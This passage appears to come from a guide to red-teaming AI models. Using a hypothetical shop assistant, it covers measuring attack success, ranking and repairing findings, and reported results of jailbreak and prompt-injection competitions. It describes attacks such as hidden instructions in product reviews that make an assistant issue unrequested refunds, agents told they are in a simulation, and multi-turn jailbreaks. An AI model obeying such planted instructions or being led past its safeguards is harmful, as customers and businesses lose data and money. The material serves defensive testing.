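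To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, at a high temperature and with no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study of the same model had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks and 31% for a single try at the plain requests. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but a sophisticated attack's high success rate is weak evidence for its technique if plain repetition does almost as well.

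The choice of requests can also make a rate meaningless. Some of the 160, such as those for advice on using adult dating apps, did not break the providers' rules under any reasonable reading. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered. A high success rate on such requests may mean that the model is helpful.

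Their point about grading errors is less obvious. For a single attempt at each request, the rate that a scanner reports is, on average,

$$
\text{expected ASR} = sp + f(1-p).
$$

In one example, two systems each fail on exactly half of all attacks. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports a failure rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't make the results comparable. The judge needs the same sensitivity and false-positive rate on both systems, or the testers need to know the rates and correct for them.

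The correction comes from rearranging the formula:

$$
p = \frac{\text{ASR} - f}{s - f}.
$$

In the shop's scan, the formula converts the observed rate of 5.85% to the true rate of 1%. But if the shop estimated the false-positive rate at 4% instead of the correct 5%, the formula would return 2.2%, and at 6% it would return a negative number. When successes are rare, a small error in the estimated false-positive rate makes the result badly wrong. Reading all the flagged transcripts is slower but much more dependable.

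These problems arise even when the shop compares its assistant with an earlier version. In the earlier example, the rate fell from 4% to 3% after a repair. If each scan made 8,000 independent attempts, a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But if each scan used 800 new attacks, repeated ten times each, and every attack either always succeeded or always failed, a difference that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. Using the same attacks in both scans avoids most of that uncertainty, but shows only whether the repair worked against those attacks.

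The repair may also have changed how the assistant writes. If the new version refuses in longer sentences that repeat the customer's request, a text-matching grader will flag more of its refusals, and the assistant will seem worse. If it makes the same forbidden promises in a more cautious tone, a model judge may miss more of them. Before crediting the repair with the improvement, the shop should have someone read flagged and unflagged replies from both versions without knowing which version wrote them.

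## Ranking, repairing and re-testing

Once reviewers have discarded the false alarms and grouped similar transcripts, the organization decides which of the confirmed failures to repair. It need not repair them all. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* covers more than 140 reports that outsiders had sent the company about faults in its generative AI products. About one in six led a product team to act, a rate similar to that for Google's other products.

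### Ranking four findings

Suppose the shop's list has four findings:

- **Off-topic answer.** When a customer asks for a comparison, the assistant recommends a rival's kettle.
- **Biased answer.** When customers with Polish names report a broken kettle, the assistant asks for a photograph far more often than when customers with English names send the same message.
- **Disclosed record.** The scanner logs in as one test customer and obtains the planted address of the other.
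- **Unauthorised refund.** The tester posts a product review with hidden instructions. When someone who owns the kettle asks a question about it, retrieval fetches the review and the assistant refunds the order, although nobody requested a refund.

The shop can rank the failures by asking who each one harms, what data or actions it gives access to, whether a real attacker could deliver the input, how reliably the failure repeats, and whether another control stops the damage.

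| | Disclosed record | Unauthorised refund | Biased answer | Off-topic answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | The other customer | The shop | Customers who did nothing unusual | The shop, if it loses a sale |
| What it reaches | A home address | Up to $200 per order | The proof a customer must supply | The text of one reply |
| Who can deliver it | Any logged-in customer | Anyone who can post a review | It needs no attacker | Any visitor |
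| How often it repeats | 3% | 60% | 28%, against 4% for English names | 80% |
| What else stops it | Nothing | A limit of $2,000 a day on all refunds | Nothing | Nothing |
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Ranking by success rate alone would put the off-topic answer first and the disclosed record last. An attack with a 3% success rate will probably work for someone who can keep trying, because 100 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. The rate matters more for failures that happen without an attack, since it determines how many ordinary customers they affect.

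The record ranks above the refund because the shop can't take back an address once a stranger has it, while the daily limit caps how much money it can lose. Without that limit, the refund would probably come first. A customer could buy a kettle, post the review, ask a question and keep both the kettle and the money. The same review would also trigger refunds for other owners.

Asking about delivery rules out some findings and makes others less urgent. If the tester had planted the instructions in the returns policy, which only employees can edit, an outsider would have to break into the document system to do the same. That finding would still need repair, but less urgently.

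The biased answer is the hardest finding to rank. Asking for a photograph of a broken kettle is reasonable, so the bias would only show when replies to matched messages are compared. If the extra request leads some customers to give up on refunds they are owed, the shop may be breaking discrimination law, and the finding should move above the refund finding.

### What published severity rules say

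Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (August 2023) announced a severity classification for AI vulnerabilities, intended to give outside researchers and Microsoft's own engineers a common framework for discussing impact. A prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. It is Important if the attack needs some action by the user, such as a click. If it only influences the model's output, Microsoft calls it a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its principles for responsible AI.

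Under these rules, the disclosed record is Critical. The refund is Critical or Important, depending on whether asking an ordinary question about a kettle counts as user interaction. The other two findings are content-related, and so is a jailbreak that affects only the person who typed it. Getting the model to reveal its system instructions is out of scope, even if they are confidential. Scanners often report such leaks, but a shop can rank these reports near the bottom if its instructions contain nothing secret. It should remove any password from the instructions.

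Google's bug-bounty rules set out which outside reports the company pays for, so they are only an indirect guide to severity. The *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded jailbreaks "in your own session". Google (2023) also excluded harm already possible with other tools, such as an answer available online.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, Google moved AI bug reports into a new programme in October 2025, with a top reward of $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* says that the programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, but the highest rewards are for unauthorised account changes and data theft, which an injection can cause. Google therefore seems to pay for the damage rather than the injection itself.

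In *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, Google still asks people to report content failures, using the feedback function inside each product because it records the user's context and the model version. Engineers need both to diagnose the model's behaviour, and a bounty report may lack them.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, uses a formula. Version 0.8 of its scoring system for AI agents starts from a CVSS score, the standard 0-to-10 rating for software vulnerabilities, and raises it according to how much power the agent has:

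$$
\text{score} = \left(B + (10-B)\cdot\frac{F}{10}\cdot T\right) M .
$$

Here $B$ is the CVSS score. $F$ is the sum of the scores for ten features of the agent, such as autonomy, access to tools and memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. $T$ reflects whether a working attack exists and is normally 0.97. $M$ is 1 when the other defences are weak and 0.67 when they are strong. OWASP calls scores from 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 and above Critical.

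The shop's assistant might score 1 for acting without approval, 1 for letting ordinary language control its tools, 0.5 for each of five other features and 0 for the remaining three, so $F = 4.5$. A jailbreak that affects only the person who typed it, and does not affect data confidentiality, record integrity or service availability, has a CVSS score of 0. With weak defences, the formula still gives it $10 \times 0.45 \times 0.97 \approx 4.4$, which is Medium. This score reflects the assistant's powers and almost nothing about the jailbreak. A team should therefore check that a finding has some security impact before applying the formula.

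Strong defences cause the opposite problem. They set $M$ to 0.67, which caps scores at 6.7, so even the worst possible flaw is rated Medium. OWASP says the value is provisional and will need to be calibrated from organisations' experience. It also warns against averaging scores or ranking findings by decimal places within a band. Its most useful advice is to restrict the agent, for example by reducing its autonomy or tools, when a finding has a low CVSS score but a high final score, because patching the technical flaw would barely reduce the risk.

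### When the person typing is the attacker

A jailbreak that appears to affect only the person who typed it can still harm others. Business Standard's *Explained* cites Microsoft's view that the consequences depend on what the safeguards were designed to prevent. If a model gives someone malicious software that works, that person can use it to attack other people.

Some AI companies have therefore begun to rate jailbreaks by what an attacker gains. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. If the attacker gains nothing beyond existing tools, the rating is 0 regardless of the other factors. Anthropic gives the example of a model jailbroken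 into finding Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. This would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour rates 0.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a similar framework for comment. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the forum advises against relying on the framework before the comment period ends. The forum also stresses that a score of zero means ordinary policies and security ratings should deal with the jailbreak, not that it is harmless.

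These scales matter most to companies that build powerful models. Someone who wants malicious software has little reason to get it from a kettle shop's AI system, but a jailbreak that works there may also work on the same model elsewhere. The shop should report the jailbreak to the model's provider, and should rank it low on its own list unless it gives access to the shop's data or tools.

Severity can be disputed even when everyone agrees on what happened. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to make Anthropic's Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite safeguards meant to prevent it. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, and Anthropic suspended both for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor, because many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities.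 The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is a good argument, but the company had an obvious interest in a low rating. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave, who leads the testing organisation FAR.AI, and his co-authors say that AI companies listen to outside researchers but dispute how severe their findings are and set repair timelines on their own. The shop has the same conflict of interest on a smaller scale if the developers who must repair a fault also decide how serious it is. Someone else should assign the ranks, using criteria that the shop wrote down before the scan.

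### The case for taking content failures seriously

A company may be liable for what its assistant tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for wrong information its website's chatbot had given a passenger about bereavement fares, and ordered it to pay him about C$800. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, and no data had leaked. The sum was small, but a shop whose assistant misstates the returns policy to thousands of customers could face many such claims.

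Users can also be physically harmed. If the assistant tells a customer that a kettle with a cracked base is safe to use, the result could be worse than the theft of $200. Microsoft's classification would not give that reply a security rating, although it might be the most dangerous reply in the scan.

A trivial failure can also reveal a weak control. Suppose the shop's 30-day limit on refunds exists only in the system instructions, next to the ban on discussing competitors. An attack that makes the assistant ignore one instruction may also make it ignore the other. The shop can test this by using the attacks that produced off-topic answers to try to get a late refund. If they work, the problem is serious. But if the refund tool checks the date itself, an off-topic answer is not evidence that refunds are at risk.

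Not every content failure is urgent. A person who spends twelve messages coaxing the assistant into insulting a rival is not harmed by the insult, and a long list of such findings can make the one about addresses easy to miss. A useful test is whether an ordinary customer could get the same reply to an honest question, and what might happen if they believed it. By that test, the kettle-safety reply and the biased answer are serious, but the recommendation of a rival's kettle is not.

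### Repairs and what they cost

The quickest repair is to change the system instructions, which takes minutes and needs no new software. This may be all the shop wants to do about the off-topic answer. For the other three findings it is only a stopgap, because the model may still not follow the new instruction. A strict instruction can also make the assistant refuse reasonable requests, so the shop has to measure both whether the change prevents the failures and whether it causes such refusals.

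Scale AI's *Fortress*, a safety benchmark, pairs each of more than 1,000 hostile prompts with a similar harmless one, and gives every model one score for harmful answers and another for wrongly refused requests. The shop could do the same by pairing a request for another customer's address with a customer's question about the address on their own order. If a repair blocks both, it has made the assistant less useful without making it better at telling them apart.

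Filters are easier to measure than most repairs. ControlPlane's tests showed that the same filter can protect one model much better than another. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by training a new filter, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic gives no figure for that increase. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* relays the company's statement that the model's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions, but that figure includes both correct and mistaken interventions.

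Even a low error rate affects many customers. If the shop has 100,000 conversations a month and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, 1,000 honest customers will have a request refused each month. The shop might accept that to prevent ten leaked addresses, but it probably wouldn't to prevent ten recommendations of a rival's kettle. The shop can estimate the percentage by running the filter on a week of real conversations, without letting it block anything, and reading what it would have blocked. Matched prompts can't provide this estimate because their harmless versions are deliberately close to what the filter should block.

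The shop can also reduce the harm of each mistake. When a filter stops a request to Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to an older model. The shop could pass blocked customers to an employee, though this would take staff time.

Narrower permissions are the best repair for the record disclosure. The order-lookup tool should take the customer's identity from the login and reject any order that belongs to someone else. The model could still call the tool for the wrong order, but the tool would not return it. Someone who received the kettle as a gift would have to ask an employee about the order instead of the assistant, though. To repair the refund failure, the shop can disable the refund tool whenever a review enters the conversation, as described in the section on design.

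To fix the biased answer, the software could also remove customers' names from the text before the model reads it and put them back in the reply. A customer's spelling or address may suggest the same thing as a name, so the tester should repeat the matched messages with those clues too. A stronger repair is to let ordinary code decide when a claim needs a photograph, based on the product and its price.

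An approval step requires an employee to check a refund before the shop pays it. If the shop makes 3,000 refunds a month and each takes two minutes to check, that is 100 hours of work. Checking only refunds above $50 would save most of that time if most refunds are small, but an attacker would then stay below $50. The employee also needs to see the customer's message. Most people would approve the refund in the fourth finding if the screen showed only "kettle, broken, $45", but the message would reveal that the customer never asked for a refund.

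Removing the refund tool ends this kind of attack. The assistant could instead link the customer to a form, and ordinary software could check the claim. This makes refunds slower for everyone, so it suits a shop with few refunds better than one with thousands. But if an employee already checks every payment, the shop loses very little by removing the tool.

### Replaying the old attacks

After a repair, the tester reruns the successful attacks with the same accounts, orders and planted review. By the rule of three, the attack that disclosed the record must fail about 100 times in a row before the shop can conclude that its success rate has fallen below 3%. If the repair is in code, a better check is to call the order-lookup tool directly with another customer's order number and confirm that it rejects the request.

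Conversations are harder to replay than single messages. In the original attack, the attacker's sixth message may have responded to the assistant's fifth reply. If the repaired assistant replies differently, that message no longer makes sense, and the attack fails for a reason unrelated to security.

The tester should replay the harmless counterparts at the same time. Otherwise an assistant that has started to refuse everything will appear to be fixed.

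### Letting the attacker adapt

A real attacker will adapt the attack to the repair, so the tester should tell the attacking model that a filter exists and let it see each refusal. The model should have the same goals and number of attempts as in the original scan.

A filter can do very well in the replay but fail this test. Suppose the shop's scan produced 200 successful attack messages, each of which works half the time when repeated, and the developers train a filter on them. Most of the messages came from a few of the scanner's templates, so the filter learns their wording and blocks 99% of the 200, but only 10% of attacks worded differently. If half of the messages that get through still succeed, the success rate in the replay falls from 50% to 0.5%.

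An adaptive attacker then writes 20 new versions of an attack for each goal. Without the filter, suppose each version would have a 5% chance of success. With it, the chance is $0.9 \times 0.05 = 4.5\%$. If the attempts are independent, the chance of reaching a goal at least once is

$$
1-(1-0.05)^{20} \approx 64\% \quad\text{without the filter, and}\quad 1-(1-0.045)^{20} \approx 60\% \quad\text{with it.}
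$$

| Test | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the 200 messages, per attempt | 50% | 0.5% |
| New versions, per attempt | 5% | 4.5% |
| New versions, at least one success in 20 | 64% | 60% |

In the replay, the filter appears to have almost solved the problem, but it would hardly hinder an attacker who can rewrite messages. If every scan message came from the same two test customers, the filter may have learned to recognise their names, which would be even less useful than recognising the templates.

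Developers can catch some of this before the adaptive test by leaving some of the scan's attacks out of the filter's training data. They should hold back whole families, such as every attack that uses an encoding or every attack that builds up gradually over a conversation. If they pick messages at random, near-copies of the same template will end up in both the training data and the held-out set, and the filter will seem to handle new attacks when it has only memorised old ones.

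Like a replay, Anthropic's figure of over 99% covers only the specific technique in the Amazon report, so it doesn't show how often a rewritten version would succeed. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks and considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports tests of four leading models that suggest how much the attacker's skill can matter. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as cybersecurity. On Grok 4.5, the 1,000 random attacks yielded 63 universal jailbreaks, while the 500 expert-guided ones yielded 385. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted both sets completely. FAR.AI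 calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model can withstand known techniques and still fail against a new one.

### After each change

A repair can stop working when another part of the system changes, most clearly when the model is replaced. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports tests by the company Gray Swan in which hidden instructions compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time. A shop that switches models to save money could undo months of work on its instructions. The provider may also change a filter that the shop depends on, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

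A full adaptive test after every small edit would cost too much. Replaying 200 old attacks ten times each takes about 33 minutes at 60 single messages a minute, so the shop can do this after any change to the instructions and on a regular schedule to catch changes by the provider. An adaptive test makes sense after a change of model, a new tool or a new source of documents, because each can open a route that the old attacks don't cover. A substantial rewrite of the instructions also justifies one. For a minor edit, the attacker can concentrate on the rules that changed.

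The shop should also reconsider the failures it chose to accept. Suppose it ranked the assistant's tendency to invent generous returns policies as a low priority because employees checked every refund. If the shop later lets the refund tool approve claims based on what the assistant told the customer, it can end up paying refunds under an invented policy, and that failure should move near the top of the list.

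## What large tests of models and agents have found

Public competitions and independent tests are often more informative than vendors' scans, because the organisers usually publish how many attempts the attackers made and what counted as a success. In the two largest competitions, attackers broke every model at least once, but some models took many times more attempts to break than others.

### The Agent Red Teaming competition

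Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents (models that act through tools) in an online competition run by Gray Swan, a security-testing company. The prizes came to $171,800. Zou, Lin and colleagues report the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was among the sponsors. So were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models were among the targets.

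The attackers faced 22 models in 44 scenarios with simulated tools, and did not know which model they were attacking. Each scenario had a rule to break. In one, an assistant for medical clerks held the records of 100 patients and was instructed to look up only the current user. The attacker had to obtain another patient's record. In another, the attacker had to make a sales agent charge $350 for a vial of insulin when the legal limit was $35.

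An automated judge decided whether each attack had succeeded, and experts from the British and American AI institutes handled appeals. Competitors had good reason to appeal when the judge rejected a real success but not when it accepted a false one, so the remaining errors probably make the models look somewhat easier to attack than they were.

Over 60,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and every model broke its rules in every kind of task that the competitors attacked. The average success rate was 3.3% per attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the at-least-once formula would give

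$$
1-(1-0.033)^{10} \approx 29\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-(1-0.033)^{100} \approx 97\%
$$

for the chance of a success within 10 and within 100 attempts.

The attempts were not independent, because competitors saw each reply before revising their next message and could reuse good templates in other scenarios. The average also mixes easy targets with hard ones. If 6.1% of attempts succeeded against half the targets and 0.5% succeeded against the other half, the average would still be 3.3%, but only about 70% of the targets would be compromised within 100 attempts.

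The paper's best-known result, that nearly all agents broke their rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 queries, comes from a different experiment. After the competition, Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks, up to five for each pairing of model and scenario, and ran them against 19 models. A single query was enough in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. After ten queries, most models had failed in almost all of the scenarios. Because all of these attacks had already worked on some model, the experiment shows what someone with an excellent collection of attacks can do. An attacker without one should expect a success rate closer to the 3.3%.

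Zou and colleagues also report a success rate of 12.7% per user session, rather than per attempt. By that measure, direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect ones 27.1%. For forbidden actions, such as misuse of a tool, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. Competitors chose which attacks to try, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the gap is large enough that the shop should worry more about attacks in product reviews than attacks from customers.

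Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer. According to the paper, GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but did not show a matching gain in robustness. Extra reasoning time helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which uses attacks from the same competition, scores on a test of difficult science questions explain only about 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). AISI thinks the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much work its developer put into them.

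### A competition on hidden instructions

Gray Swan later held a competition solely on indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. AISI and several AI companies sponsored the competition, which offered $40,000 in prizes. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the paper's co-authors, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped design the analysis.

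Success was harder than in the earlier competition because the attacker had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and also keep the user from noticing. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The attack succeeds only if the assistant follows these instructions and the summary looks normal to the user. In most scenarios, software checked the action and a model judge checked the final reply.

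Competitors succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. They could try an attack before asking for a verdict, and they submitted only 67,634 of their attempts for judging. Of those, 12.8% succeeded.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that every model failed and that the models differed sharply. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers broke Gemini in all 37 of the scenarios that counted towards the results, and Claude in 13. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of breaking Gemini within about 8 attempts and Claude within about 139.

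An outsider would usually have a harder time than the competitors, who could see the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Someone who posts a review on the shop's website sees neither the customer's conversation nor the names of the assistant's tools. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. That seems reasonable for attackers of similar skill, but a more skilled attacker could exceed the bound, and the competition did not allow attacks that develop over several turns.

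The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude. If a vendor builds a scanner's fixed library of attacks by attacking weak models, a strong model can therefore get a nearly perfect score without having faced a serious attack.

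In 63 nearly identical attacks, attackers told the agent it was inside a simulation. These attacks worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. Dziemian and colleagues take this as evidence of a weakness in how models generally learn to follow instructions, and they recommend designs that prevent untrusted text from influencing an agent's decisions.

This competition also found only a weak relation between capability and robustness (a correlation of −0.31). With 13 models, the true relation could be anything from none to fairly strong. The result therefore doesn't settle whether capability protects a model, but it does show that a buyer can't infer security from capability.

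### Single messages and longer conversations

Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 closed models, which are models that developers do not release for download. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compares single-message attacks with multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker continues the conversation and adapts. Cisco sent 2,006 single messages to each model and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. An attack counted as a success if Cisco's own evaluation process had recorded that the attacker achieved their aim. Conley and Chang did not recheck those verdicts.

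Single messages succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time, and multi-turn attacks between 7.9% and 88.3%. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
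| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look almost equally secure when tested with single messages, but in longer conversations GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often. A company whose assistant holds conversations should not rely on a single-message score.

Attacks on Amazon's Nova models succeeded less often in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test. Extra turns cannot by themselves make a model safer, because an attacker who may send several messages can begin with the one that works by itself. The lower multi-turn rates must come from some other difference between the two tests, such as the requests they contained or the way Cisco counted attacks. That difference may also have affected the other models' results, so the table is not a pure measure of what extra turns do.

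The Grok result is more convincing because Cisco ran the same test on the same model and changed only whether reasoning was on. Turning it on cut the multi-turn attack success rate by almost 45 percentage points. A shop that turned reasoning off to get faster replies might not realise that this also made its assistant much easier to attack successfully.

Small differences in the multi-turn column mean little. Cisco made about 466 multi-turn attacks per model, but these came from only about 97 conversations. If attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, a rate of 12% could have a margin of error of six or seven points instead of three. That would be too wide to rank most of the eight models whose rates fall between 7.9% and 16.2%, but the gap between Claude and Grok is too large for this error to explain.

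Cisco chose many of its prompts because they were likely to succeed, and it tested the models without an application's instructions or filters, so its rates do not estimate how often a deployed assistant fails. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the outcome. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026), the findings will inform Cisco's AI Defense product, and the researchers conclude that companies need protection outside the model. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre, who had no product to sell, reached a similar conclusion about prompt injection.

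Scale AI, another company that sells this kind of testing, tested only whether models would help with cyberattacks. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), published in November, describes a test of six models from September. People wrote 1,849 single-message prompts covering eight kinds of attack capability and 20 ways of persuading a model to cooperate. A model judge counted a reply as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

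The worst result, 44%, came from a model that anyone can download. All the closed models stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. Those two low rates suggest that the judge does not often mistake refusals for violations, since such mistakes would have raised them. It may still make more mistakes on models that give longer and more helpful answers, and it may miss some violations.

In Scale's grading method, human graders rate the request before they read the reply, since a dangerous reply can make an innocent question look malicious. They then assess how much the reply would help someone cause harm. A working program that scans for weaknesses is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user had named a victim, a difference that a simple success rate would hide. Oathout and colleagues also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure,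 because most people who ask about security are developers, students or defenders.

The test's main limitation is that it used only single messages. Cisco had already found that a model can do well on those and still do badly in conversation. A closed model that scored below 1% might do worse against an attacker who splits a task into harmless-looking parts.

### Evidence that safeguards are improving

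AISI measures how long an expert has to work to find a universal jailbreak. It has found one in every system it has tested. These jailbreaks extract answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

The time needed to break a model has nevertheless changed a great deal. AISI compares two leading models released six months apart. Its expert broke one in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The other took over seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

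This comparison covers only one pair of models and requests related to biological weapons, where companies have invested heavily in safeguards. AISI found much less progress on other kinds of request and on downloadable models, since users can remove those models' safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the leader of AISI's red team says that the latest models from some companies take about 30 minutes to break and those from others about five hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in spring 2026. This suggests that strong safeguards have spread beyond biology, at least at one company.

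Prompt injection results have also improved. Anthropic's *system cards*, the safety documents that accompany its models, often give attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, which reports that attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The rates for the previous model, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. On the same test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

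The next table compares some of Anthropic's results with what the at-least-once formula predicts from a single attempt. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, a technology news site.

| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | Measured success | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
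| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8, newer test | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, newer test | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The measured rate is lower than the prediction in every case, and the gap is largest after many attempts. The most likely explanation is that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and never succeed in others during the test. A security team that uses a single-attempt rate to predict the success rate of a long attack of the same kind will therefore tend to overestimate it. The rows for different models can't be compared because the tests used different attacks and scenarios.

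OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, measured per query, up from 96.23%. The failure rate therefore fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. At the new rate, an attacker would still have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 independent attempts.

OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also uses GPT-Red's tests to measure that improvement, so Astra may have learned to resist GPT-Red better than it resists other attackers. OpenAI's jailbreak tests are stronger evidence of general progress because they include attackers that played no part in training, and Astra still did better than earlier models. In the multi-turn version, the model passes only if none of the attacker's allowed attempts gets harmful help.

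Google has published less evidence. Google DeepMind (2025) says that training Gemini on realistic injection attacks lowered their success rate with little effect on normal tasks. But VentureBeat, which compared the companies' safety documents in June 2026, found no prompt injection results for Gemini 3. The later competition provides some outside evidence. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older model because some of the attacks, at most 14%, had been developed against it. Even if all of those worked, the success rate of the others on Gemini 2.5 Pro would be about 36%. The low rate that Gray Swan found for the newer Gemini 4 Argon also suggests that Gemini models have become more resistant.

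In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attackers defeated published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

The best recent scores may not hold against attackers like these. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, describes the test behind the Opus 5 figures as a set of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the two government institutes. The test replays old attacks, so it includes none written specifically for Opus 5. Gray Swan also gave companies the competition attacks on their own models to help improve those models, so later models may have learned from attacks similar to those in the test.

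### What a difference in effort is worth

Nearly every model in these tests broke, but their failure rates differed widely. In the hidden-instruction competition, attacks succeeded against both Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini failed 17 times as often.

Whether that difference protects anyone depends on how quickly an attacker can make attempts and how likely they are to be noticed. If the shop's assistant accepts 60 messages a minute, a scanner would typically break a model with Gemini's rate in about 8 seconds and one with Claude's in about 2 minutes and 20 seconds. The two would look almost the same in a report that measures time in minutes. If each attempt instead requires posting a product review and waiting for a customer to ask about the product, eight reviews might go unnoticed, but 139 strange ones probably would not. The shop could make the difference matter more by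 limiting how many reviews each account can post.

AISI measures the hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, but it only has to be found once. An expert who spends seven hours finding one can use it for many requests, and if they publish it, other people need no skill to use it. Having to spend seven hours will stop a curious teenager but not a criminal group. The delay protects more if the developer can detect the attack and repair the weakness quickly, which is possible for a model on the developer's own servers but not for one that people have already downloaded.

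### From a model to a whole application

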